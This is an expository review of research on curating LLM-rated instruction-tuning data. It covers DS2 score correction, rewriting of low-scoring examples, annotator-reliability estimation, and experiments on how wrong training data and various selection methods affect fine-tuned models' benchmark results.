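*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents DS2, a method meant to correct a grader's scores without paying people to check any of them. The researchers combined five instruction datasets, including Alpaca and OpenAssistant, into a pool of 300,000 examples. GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, each scored every example from 1 to 10. The researchers merged scores of 1 to 4 into the lowest grade and 9 and 10 into the highest, leaving a scale from 0 to 5.

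The prompt called for ratings of rarity, complexity and informativeness, followed by an overall rating, but did not mention correctness. The "true score" that DS2 is meant to recover is therefore the overall rating an example deserves on those three criteria, so a simple question with a correct answer may deserve a low score.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, DS2 represents a grader's errors with a transition matrix, T. Each of its 36 entries, Tᵢⱼ, corresponds to a true score of i and an observed score of j.

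DS2 has only one score per example from each grader, so it can't compare repeated scores for the same example. It uses the scores of similar examples instead. A separate model converts each example into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. DS2 assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score, so it can treat their three scores as repeated scores for one example.

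Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) developed this approach for mislabelled images in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*. The invented pool shows how it works with two grades. If neighbours are always alike in validity and the grader's errors are independent, these are the shares of passes:

| Event | Formula | Share | Share if neighbours were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
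| An example passes | θs + (1 − θ)f | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| An example and its nearest neighbour both pass | θs² + (1 − θ)f² | 46.6% | 36.1% |
| An example and both neighbours pass | θs³ + (1 − θ)f³ | 40.1% | 21.7% |

A researcher can count these shares without knowing which examples are valid. Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns, θ, s and f, if the grader passes valid examples more often than invalid ones. With six scores, there are 35 unknowns, 30 in the matrix and five in the distribution of true scores. To find them, DS2 uses the frequencies of all 6 single scores, 36 pairs and 216 triples. Zhu and colleagues prove that these frequencies determine a unique matrix if the assumptions hold.

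According to the estimated matrices, GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly between adjacent scores, while the two smaller graders made more errors, and larger ones. These patterns changed little with a different embedding model.

### How DS2 corrects scores and chooses examples

The matrix indicates how many scores are wrong, but not which ones. Among the Nᵢ examples with an observed score of i, the expected number of errors is

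Nᵢ × (1 − Tᵢᵢ pᵢ / P(observed score i)),

where pᵢ is the share of the pool whose true score is i. For passes in the invented pool, the part in brackets is 1 − 0.90 × 0.54 / 0.601, or 19.1%, which matches the share of invalid examples that got through the filter.

DS2 uses cosine similarity to measure how well an example's score matches its neighbours' scores, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It ranks all the examples with a given score by this measure and marks the worst matches as errors, up to the expected number. If an example has a score of 5 and its neighbours have 2, 2 and 3, the similarity is 0 for a score of 5, 0.45 for a 3 and 0.89 for a 2, so the proposed replacement for the 5 is a 2.

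This procedure tends to pull scores towards the most common score. High scores were rare in the pool and 3s were common, so many examples that deserved a 5 probably had neighbours with 3s. Pang and colleagues found that correction reduced the number of high scores and greatly increased the number of 3s. They added a confidence setting to limit how many scores the method changes.

The final step adds diversity by giving each example a second score, which is higher the further the example lies from its nearest neighbours. DS2 starts with the examples whose corrected score is 5, takes the most unusual ones first, and moves down to 4 and below only if there are not enough 5s. DEITA, by contrast, only skipped near-copies.

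Score correction and the diversity score partly conflict in DS2. The diversity score favours examples without close neighbours, but the corrected scores of these examples are the least certain, because an example is more likely to deserve the same score as its neighbours when they are very close.

### Results on 300,000 examples

Pang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on sets of 10,000 examples, each chosen in a different way, and on the full pool. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM has school mathematics problems, and TyDiQA has questions in nine languages.

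| Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM | BIG-bench Hard | TyDiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 33.5 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| All 300,000 | 63.5 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 57.7 |
| Random 10,000 | 63.4 | 39.1 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 57.4 |
| DS2, uncorrected scores | 63.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| DS2, corrected scores | 64.0 | 50.3 | 67.5 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 61.4 |

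DS2's selection beat both the random sample and the full pool on average. Most of its four-point lead over the random sample was already there before correction, and more than half of that lead came from TruthfulQA. The random sample did better on BIG-bench Hard.

Correction itself added 1.2 points to the average. It raised three scores and lowered those for TruthfulQA and BIG-bench Hard. Nearly all of the gain comes from GSM, where the score rose 5.5 points. The researchers used only 200 GSM problems, so that is a difference of 11 problems. Without GSM, the average gain would be 0.15 points.

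A single gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence, because training a model twice on the same data can produce a larger difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, trained the same Llama model on a pool made from the same five datasets, using two random seeds. Judging by the standard deviation they report, the two averages on these five benchmarks were about 1.8 points apart.

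The full set of DS2 experiments provides better evidence for correcting scores. Pang and colleagues tested correction with three graders, two base models and three ways of choosing examples, including versions of AlpaGasus and DEITA. Correction raised the average test score in 15 of the 18 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one, for a mean gain of about 0.7 points. The comparisons share test questions and some training data, so they are not fully independent, but correction probably helps a little. It did not help consistently with open-ended questions. When GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama models' answers with those of a model trained on the full pool, correcting GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for the training examples lowered DS2's win rate from 75.4% to 71.9%, counting each tie as half a win.

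The advantage over the full pool also depends on the base model. The older Llama 2 7B averaged 38.0 when trained on all the data and 36.6 when trained on the data DS2 selected with corrected GPT-4o-mini scores. The full pool's lead was much larger on MMLU, where it scored 50.1 against 40.2.

Between 60% and 70% of the examples DS2 chose came from WizardLM, a dataset that makes up a third of the pool. ChatGPT wrote WizardLM's examples, and their responses are on average more than six times as long as Alpaca's. A comparison with a random sample from WizardLM alone would have shown how much of DS2's advantage comes from judging individual examples and how much from favouring one source.

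### The comparison with LIMA

Pang and colleagues also used DS2 to choose 1,000 examples, the same number as in the hand-picked LIMA set. Llama 3.1 averaged 50.2 on the five benchmarks after training on LIMA. After training on the DS2 examples, it averaged 54.8 when DS2 used GPT-4o-mini's scores, 51.2 when it used the Mistral grader's and 49.3 when it used the Llama grader's.

The higher average with GPT-4o-mini comes almost entirely from TyDiQA, where DS2 scored 60.5 and LIMA 38.3. On the other four benchmarks, DS2 averaged 53.4 and LIMA 53.2. DS2's pool includes OpenAssistant's conversations in many languages, which may explain its lead on TyDiQA even if its individual examples are no better than LIMA's. The selections based on the other two graders scored only 14.3 and 4.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 32.1 for LIMA and 33.5 for the model before training.

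On LIMA's own 300 test prompts, DS2 did worse than LIMA when it selected 1,000 examples and better when it selected 10,000. The researchers reasonably attribute the worse result to the similarity between LIMA's training and test prompts. The better result came from a set ten times as large as LIMA's, so the comparison is not equal. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so its preferences may have influenced both the selection and the results.

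### Do neighbours deserve the same score?

DS2's main assumption is that examples with similar embeddings deserve the same score. This assumption fails in the cases where a grader most needs correcting. For example, two answers to the same arithmetic question can have almost identical embeddings even though one is wrong by a single digit, and they should get different scores if correctness counts.

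Pang and colleagues print examples with their nearest neighbours to support the assumption. In one group, three nearly identical lists of uses for artificial intelligence scored 4, 3 and 1. The assumption is sensible here, and the spread of scores shows that the grader was careless. In another group, one neighbour has an instruction to delete two words from "I ate the most delicious dinner ever" and leave a valid sentence, but the output is wrong: "I ate most delicious ever". The other two examples are a good sentence containing "scrumptious" and an acceptable shortening of a sentence about food. All three scored 2, so the method would treat them as evidence that the grader is consistent and leave the faulty one alone.

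The researchers acknowledge the problem and offer two replies. First, their scores reflect rarity and informativeness as well as correctness, so a wrong answer matters less to the overall score. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes the method much less useful for finding wrong answers. Second, DS2 estimates the matrix from averages over the whole pool, so a few bad groups should do little harm. They note that the 2021 method still beat its competitors on images when 20% of examples violated the assumption. This reasoning applies to the estimate of how many scores are wrong, but not to DS2's correction of an individual score, which depends on that example's own neighbours.

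They also measured how far each example's score was from its two neighbours' scores. Before correction, the average gap was one point or less for 81% of examples with GPT-4o-mini, 70% with the Mistral grader and 58% with the Llama grader. After correction, all three figures were between 79% and 83%. This increase doesn't independently support the assumption behind the correction, because the correction makes scores more like their neighbours'. Even the initial figures show only that similar examples got similar scores, and random pairs would often be close too, since so many scores were 3. The researchers say they could not test the assumption directly because they had no true scores, but people could have graded a few hundred groups of neighbours.

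*Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022), two of whose authors later worked on DS2, had already given reason for caution about estimating transition matrices on text. It tested three estimation methods on text and tabular data. Their average errors were around 0.1 or more on most datasets, compared with about 0.05 on a standard image dataset. With two possible labels and a noise rate of 0.3, guessing one half for every probability would give an error of 0.2. Embedding models have improved since then, so the problem may be smaller now.

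Perhaps more importantly, DS2 uses one transition matrix for the whole pool, which assumes that an example's length, style or topic doesn't affect the chance of an error. If a grader overrates long, confident answers, and the neighbours of such answers are also long and confident, all of them will get high scores and the method will treat their shared bias as accuracy. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a single matrix is a strong assumption and suggest estimating separate ones for different groups of examples. That would let error rates vary between groups, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects every example in a group equally.

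*LM-mixup* (2025) applies the same idea to training a model that writes new examples. It estimates the quality of each new example from its neighbours' scores and the transition matrix, then uses the estimate as a reward. It has the same weakness, since a wrong answer can receive a high reward if its neighbours have high scores.

### Rewriting examples with low scores

Yang and colleagues used DS2's correction to find low-scoring examples, but rewrote them instead of discarding them. GPT-4o-mini scored the five-dataset pool on the same criteria, and the researchers selected examples with corrected scores of 0 to 2. They excluded material whose layout matters, such as code and tables, leaving 123,786 examples.

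The method groups examples with very similar embeddings and picks representatives from each group. GPT-4o-mini then combines representatives into new examples. It classifies two sources as being about the same, related or unrelated subjects, and this determines which three of nine rewriting strategies it tries. For each strategy, it writes an instruction and a response, then checks whether the result keeps the key terms and contains a clear question, the necessary context and a direct answer. If a check fails, a fixed rule adds a repair instruction to the prompt and the model tries again, up to three attempts in total. A second round of checks and repairs changes only the response. The process produced 54,888 new examples.

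The table shows average scores on the five benchmarks used in the DS2 study. The selections from low-scoring data are the same size as the rewritten set.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| All 300,932 examples | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| High-scoring examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Low-scoring examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random selection from the low-scoring examples | 48.3 | 54.7 |
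| DS2 selection from the low-scoring examples | 48.5 | 55.8 |
| Simple merging, without the checks | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Rule-guided rewriting | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Training on the low-scoring examples still raised Llama's average by more than five points, so they were not useless. Both models did better when trained on the rewritten examples than on the low-scoring originals. Simple merging gave no such benefit, so the checks and repairs seem important. The rewritten examples' lead over the full pool is less certain. For Llama it is 0.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. For Mistral it is 3.5 points, but two runs on the full pool differed by about 15 points on MMLU alone.

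The researchers also examined 30 of the rewritten examples by hand. Of these, 28 had a clear question, but only 18 had an answer consistent with itself and faithful to the sources, and only 14 (47%) passed all five criteria. With a sample this small, the true pass rate could be from about 30% to 65%. The observed rate is no better than the 54% of valid examples in the Self-Instruct audit, although the criteria differ. The benchmark gains are therefore not evidence that rewriting made most examples correct. As Yang and colleagues point out, rewriting also changed the mix of tasks and subjects, which may explain some of the improvement.

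### Learning each annotator's reliability during training

DS2 corrects scores before training begins. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability while the model is training. REALM's labels are the answers the model should learn to give, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, rather than quality grades. The method needs only the labels and a record of who gave each one.

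REALM gives each annotator i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1, and models the chance that this annotator gives label y to question Q as

P(y | Q, i) = βᵢ P_model(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ) / K,

where K is the number of possible labels. An annotator with β = 1 follows the model's own probabilities, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

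Suppose there are four possible labels, and an annotator chooses one that the model gives a 5% probability. If β is 0.9, the formula gives 0.045 + 0.025 = 0.07. The first term, which comes from the model's probability, is 64% of the total, so training pushes the model towards the label with 64% of the usual force. If β is 0.1, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.225 = 0.23, and the force drops to about 2%. An unreliable annotator's surprising labels therefore have almost no influence.

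Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, but REALM can work with one because the model learns from many questions at once. An annotator who often contradicts what the model has learned from everyone else will end up with a low β. But if most annotators make the same mistake, the model can learn it and give the careful annotators a low β instead.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four text datasets with labels from real annotators. On the three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On the personal-attacks dataset, where every item kept all its labels, REALM reached 93.5% accuracy with Google's 250-million-parameter Flan-T5. The same model reached 91.6% when trained on labels combined by Dawid and Skene's method, 84.9% when trained on majority votes and 96.3% when trained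 on the correct labels. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

The researchers built each group from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. An ordinary group would have more people in the middle, so the gains would probably be smaller. In simulations with three or more possible labels, annotators who were right 90% of the time got reliability estimates (β) between 0.81 and 0.99, but with only two possible labels, the estimate fell as low as 0.28. Pass-or-fail grades would have the same problem because they also allow only two labels.

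REALM needs a fixed set of labels, so it can't correct free-text responses directly. It could in principle train a model grader on people's grades from A to D, though Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test this. The formula would also fit quality graders less well than careless crowd workers, because a severe grader consistently chooses low grades rather than guessing at random. Since each annotator has a single β for a given task, the model can't represent someone who judges short answers well but is too generous to long ones. The researchers propose letting β vary with the content of each question, but have not tried it.

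## How much wrong data harms a model, and whether filtering beats random choice, 2024 to 2026

Filtering is worthwhile only if wrong examples do real harm and the filter picks a better training set than random choice would. Self-Instruct had already raised doubts about the harm, since its data greatly improved GPT-3 even though nearly half of the sampled examples were faulty. From 2024, researchers tested both assumptions more directly. Some mixed known proportions of wrong answers into training data, and others compared selection methods with random choice on pools of up to 5.8 million examples.

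### GPT-4o trained on known shares of wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. In every field except code, they ran the experiment once with obvious errors and once with subtle ones. A model trained mostly on obvious errors told a student saving for a future family to put everything into high-risk stocks. One trained mostly on subtle errors said that US patents go to the first person to invent something, a rule since replaced by one that favours the first to file.

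A model judge graded each trained model's answers to new questions on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous". The table shows how many of about 100 answers the judge graded poor or dangerous for models trained on obvious errors.

| Wrong answers in training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
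| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper's abstract says that training on 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but its results section describes the effect of the same amounts as insignificant. The results section is right when harm is measured by how often the model gave bad answers, which were rare until half of the training data was wrong.

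With 10% of the training data wrong, the number of excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. The training itself seems to have lowered the grades, perhaps because the correct examples were plainer or shorter than GPT-4o's usual answers. The wrong data was probably not the main cause, since the finance model still gave 17 excellent answers when half of its data was wrong. Training on an entirely correct set would have settled the question, but the point marked "100% correct" in the paper's graphs is GPT-4o with no extra training.

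Subtle errors did less damage in these tests. With 75% of the answers subtly wrong, the law model gave 10 bad answers, compared with 41 when the errors were obvious. Some of that difference may be due to the judge, which could easily have missed subtle errors in the trained models' answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models questions unrelated to the training data, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil. On these questions, subtle errors in the training data did more harm than obvious ones. With 90% of the training answers subtly wrong, the judge rated 39% of the finance model's answers and 47% of the law model's as harmful, compared with 23% and 30% when the errors were obvious. No model gave harmful answers when at least half of its training answers were correct. The code models gave no harmful answers at any proportion of wrong training data, which is surprising because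 Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Wrong labels and misspelled inputs

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, reported that wrong labels did no harm. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, once with correct ratings and once with deliberately wrong ones. They tested both versions on other tasks: judging whether reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and the film site IMDB were positive, and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

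| Training | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 51.5% | 9.8% |
| Amazon reviews, correct ratings | 15.9% | 48.7% | 3.3% |
| Amazon reviews, wrong ratings | 16.8% | 48.8% | 4.0% |

This experiment is weak evidence for Krishna and colleagues' suggestion that a model can learn the underlying structure of the data even from wrong labels, though they may be right. Both trained versions did worse than the original model on every task, and guessing would give 50% on IMDB. If training with correct ratings already lowers scores this much, wrong ratings have little room to lower them further. In the paper's main results, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 69.1% on IMDB and 13.0% on GSM8K, so something besides the labels must have differed in this experiment. The table also leaves out predicting the ratings of new Amazon reviews, the test on which wrong ratings should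 matter most.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data in one of three ways, then tested models on the tasks they were trained for. The first method replaced outputs by swapping "positive" and "negative", substituting a random answer to a question, or pairing a sentence with an unrelated translation. The second added typing errors only to the inputs, and the third did the same with grammatical mistakes. The table shows results for the two larger models, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. Each task has its own measure, and higher is better.

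| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong outputs | 30% wrong outputs | 40% wrong outputs | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
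| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong outputs did the most harm, while typing errors hardly mattered. Training penalised the models only for failing to predict the output, so they were not trained to reproduce misspelled inputs. A grader who marks down an example for a typing error in the instruction may therefore be rejecting useful training material.

The amount of harm is much less certain. Llama 2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of the labels wrong than with none wrong, and much lower on questions with 30% wrong than with 40%. More errors can't plausibly have helped, so scores must vary by many points from one training run to the next.

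### Why the results differ

The harm depends partly on whether the errors follow a pattern, as it did in Reidsma and Carletta's earlier simulations. Suppose a training set has thousands of similar positive reviews, and 40% of them, picked at random, are labelled "negative". A model that fits this data perfectly, without memorising individual reviews, will give "positive" a probability of 60%. If it always answers with the more probable label, it will be right every time. Random answers to questions do even less harm in theory, because they are scattered over thousands of possibilities, so none comes close to the correct answer's probability.

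Errors with a pattern don't cancel out this way. If annotators label every sarcastic review "positive", a model will learn to misread sarcasm, even if sarcastic reviews make up only 2% of the data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which BERT, an earlier language model, performed well despite random label errors but lost much of its accuracy with realistic ones that depended on the text. The wrong answers in Ouyang and colleagues' data also had a pattern. Many contained careless advice, and a model can learn carelessness as a general habit.

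Real models do worse than the theory predicts, even when errors are random. Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment classification fell to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped, probably because it memorised some of the wrong labels. The same review of earlier work reports that methods that train only a small number of added parameters, such as LoRA, tend to resist label errors better than training the whole model, because they have less capacity to memorise.

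The test settings may hide some of the harm. In both Ouyang and colleagues' study and the 2026 noise study, the models always chose the most probable next token. With this setting, a bad answer may appear only once it becomes more probable than a good one, which fits the steep rise in Ouyang and colleagues' results between 50% and 75% wrong data. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a model that gives a dangerous answer a 10% probability could pass these tests and still give that answer to one user in ten.

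The effect of wrong data also depends on the starting model. The original GPT-3 could learn the form of an answer even from faulty examples, whereas GPT-4o already answered nearly every question well, so more training could make it much worse but only slightly better.

These studies suggest that a modest share of scattered errors does little harm, but a majority of wrong answers does a lot. They give no safe percentage for every dataset, because the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Filtering out a small group of consistent errors could therefore help more than filtering out a larger number of unrelated ones.

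### Comparisons with several random draws

Filtering out errors does not guarantee a good training set. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compares published selection methods with five random draws of 10,000 examples each from large, varied datasets, using LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. No method consistently beat random choice by more than one point. Most of the methods' scores fell within the range of scores from the five random draws, and a few were below the lowest.

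Using several random samples is an improvement, because a method can easily look good next to one unlucky sample. In the study's significance tests, no method was better than random choice. With so few runs, such tests could miss a real advantage of a point or two, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are useless.

In *Chasing Random* (2024), Diddee and Ippolito found that a selection method that works for one dataset, subset size and benchmark may do worse than random choice when any of these changes. Selecting the examples also often took more computing than training on the full dataset, which removes one of the main reasons for using a subset.

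### How RDS+ chooses from millions of examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine ways of choosing training data, including two kinds of random choice. Their main pool had 5.8 million examples, everything that its developers had considered for an open model called TÜLU 2 before they cut the data down. The most successful method, RDS+, looks for examples that resemble the tasks the model will have to do. It works as follows:

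1. The researcher collects a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions with answers, called queries, for each target task.
2. The model that the researcher plans to train reads every query and every example in the pool. At each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the text so far.
3. RDS+ averages each text's hidden states, with weights that depend on the position of the token. This gives one list of numbers, h, for each text.
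4. It measures the similarity between a query v and an example d by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

   s(v, d) = h(v) · h(d) / (|h(v)| |h(d)|).

5. The queries take turns picking the most similar example they have not already picked, until the set is full.

The method selects examples for each query in turn, so with 100 queries and a target of 10,000 examples, it selects 100 per query. This keeps one query with many close matches from filling the whole set. For several tasks, the method scores each example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, then selects examples for each task in turn.

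Two of the other methods also compare examples with the queries but use separate embedding models, NV-Embed and GTR. A third, LESS, checks whether training on an example would change the model's weights in the same direction as training on the queries would. The remaining methods don't use the queries. One picks the outputs that the model predicts least well (highest perplexity), and another picks outputs with mid-range perplexity. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) picks examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the answer.

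### Results on up to 5.8 million examples

The table shows averages over seven tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, hard reasoning problems, questions in several languages, programming, reading comprehension and open-ended requests. For the first two columns, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test. For the last, they trained it on one set of 326,000 examples for all seven. Balanced random choice draws equally from each source in the pool.

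| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too costly | Not tested |
| NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

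None of the methods that ignore the queries beat plain random choice. Choosing the highest perplexity gave the lowest average in the first two columns and the second lowest in the third. This is not surprising, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues had used high perplexity as a sign that an output might be wrong. In the last column, only GTR and RDS+ beat balanced random choice. RDS+ also beat TÜLU 2's hand-built mixture, which scored 49.5.

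RDS+ has an advantage over a general quality filter because its queries came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, though they were not the test questions themselves. This let it select examples suited to the tested tasks. To check how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues replaced the queries with requests from other collections. The average score was 50.4 with difficult requests from Arena Hard, almost as good as before, and 47.8 with ordinary user requests from WildChat, about the same as balanced random choice.

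Results were less encouraging on a second pool, the data behind the newer model TÜLU 3. The researchers chose 939,000 examples from it and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. RDS+ averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice and 73.3 for the official TÜLU 3 mixture. Its 1.4-point lead over random choice is modest for a single training run. When the queries came from Arena Hard, the average fell to 67.3, far below random choice. That model was the best at open-ended requests but scored 66.3 on reading comprehension, compared with 87.4 for balanced random choice.

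RDS+ takes a lot of computing because the model has to read the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training on a token takes three times as much computing as reading it, and they trained for two passes. If all examples were equally long, choosing 10,000 from 5.8 million would therefore take nearly 100 times as much computing as training on them. Choosing 326,000 would take about three times as much as training on them, but the two together would take less than a quarter of the computing needed to train on the full pool. The model trained on those 326,000 scored about the same as one trained on all 5.8 million. Ivison and colleagues found that, counting the computing used for choosing, RDS+ beats random choice only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

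These results don't settle whether quality grades are useful because, unlike AlpaGasus and DS2, none of the nine methods uses grades from people or from a model. RDS+ doesn't check whether answers are correct, and a wrong answer to a relevant question can be as similar to a query as a right one. Its success is evidence for choosing relevant examples, but it doesn't show whether choosing correct ones helps.

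### Small pools where selection still wins

Two studies from 2026 found that careful selection beats training on everything, both with pools of well under 100,000 examples. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose between 5% and 15% of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and did the same for a version with answers by GPT-4. They trained five small adapters on GPT-2 and measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example pushes the adapters' parameters to change. Each example's score was

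u = [(G₁ − G₂) / G₁] × (1 / V₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the gradient in the first and second training passes, and V₂ is how much the five adapters differ in the second. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.) If the gradient shrinks from 4 to 1 and V₂ is 0.5, the score is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. If the adapters disagree three times as much, it drops to 0.5. The method therefore prefers examples that are quick to learn and that affect all the adapters in much the same way.

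Two model judges compared the trained Llama 2 models with ones trained on the full data. Yuan and colleagues report 1 plus the difference between wins and losses as a share of all comparisons, so 1.10 means that wins exceeded losses by 10 percentage points. When they trained all of the model's parameters on 10% of the data, the chosen examples scored between 1.06 and 1.16 and random ones between 0.93 and 0.98. Random examples did slightly worse than the full data in all four cases, so the benefit didn't come simply from training on less data. In the human evaluation, models trained on the chosen examples won 44 comparisons and lost 37 on one dataset, and won 49 and lost 43 on the other. This evidence is weaker because chance could easily explain both results, and because the comparison was with the full-data model rather than one trained on random examples.

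Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, scored each example by putting it in the prompt as a worked example and measuring how much easier the answers to related instructions became to predict. They gave more weight to help with less similar instructions and skipped examples that were too close to one already chosen. On the same kind of measure, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 10% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca scored 1.215 against the same model trained on the full data. Without the rule against similar examples, the score fell to 1.155, so diversity accounted for a good part of the gain.

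These general tests had no random 10% for comparison, so they can't show how much of the gain came from choosing well. A medical test did include a random sample. Llama 3.1 averaged 50.3% on three sets of medical questions after training on the chosen 30% of a medical dataset, 35.8% after training on a random 30%, and 52.0% after training on all of it. The random score is suspiciously low. A random 30% has roughly the same makeup as the full dataset, so scoring 16 points below the full dataset suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

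Another of Han and Huang's results suggests that many different subsets may work about equally well, with no single best one. They compared the top 10% of the Alpaca data by IFD with the top 10% by their own method, which ranks examples by how well each one helped with others. The two selections overlapped by 10.1%, almost exactly what chance would produce. Yet the IFD selection scored 1.198 against the full data, nearly as good as the 1.215 for their own.

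### Pool size, diversity and the choice of test

One explanation for the conflicting results is the size of the pool. Selecting 10% of Alpaca keeps 5,200 examples, while selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million keeps less than 0.2%. A stricter selection relies more on the score, so the score's strengths and weaknesses both have more effect on which examples are kept.

IFD's average fell from 38.7 to 35.8 when the pool grew, which suggests that the score is consistently biased towards something other than usefulness. Random errors in the score wouldn't cause this drop. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top 5% of a pool would average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and the top 0.2% about 1.6. Even an unreliable score should therefore pick better examples from a larger pool. Ivison and colleagues found that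 the perplexity and IFD methods each selected disproportionately from particular sources. In a pool of millions, one such source can fill the whole selection and leave out entire skills.

Losing variety matters a lot in TÜLU 2's pool, where two collections supply most of the examples. Drawing equally from each source there raised the score for random choice from 44.5 to 47.5, without judging the examples. Losing variety probably matters less in Alpaca, where one model wrote all the answers in a similar style.

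Pool size can't be the whole explanation, because Diddee and Ippolito's pools had no more than 200,000 examples and selection was still unreliable. The choice of test explains some of the rest. Yuan and colleagues relied on model judges and open-ended requests, whereas six of Ivison and colleagues' seven tests have answers that a program can check. With the 200,000-example pool, IFD had the best score of any method on open-ended requests, 45.9 compared with 33.2 for balanced random choice, but on reading comprehension it scored 57.9 compared with 80.6. If the study had tested only open-ended requests, IFD would have looked like the best method. However, Han and Huang's chosen examples also beat the full data on most of their fixed-answer tests, so judges' preferences don't fully explain the gains on small pools.

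### Filters that agree with people

Researchers often check a filter by measuring how well its grades match people's, assuming that a closer match means better training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *DataComp-LM*, but they used web pages for pre-training rather than synthetic instructions, so their results apply here only by analogy.

One filter, AskLLM, had a language model decide whether a page would be helpful for training. Others used fastText, a much simpler program that learns to distinguish two sets of text by their words and short phrases. In the best version, one set was ordinary web pages and the other combined instruction examples with popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers trained a new model on the pages each filter kept and scored it across 22 tasks on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect).

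They also had people judge the quality of a sample of pages. They measured each filter's agreement with these judgments as the chance that it ranks a page people liked above one they disliked, so 50% means no agreement. AskLLM had the highest agreement, at about 82%, but the model trained on its pages scored only about 28.5. Several fastText filters had lower agreement, but models trained on their pages scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters both had about 73% agreement, so this measure did not help to tell them apart.

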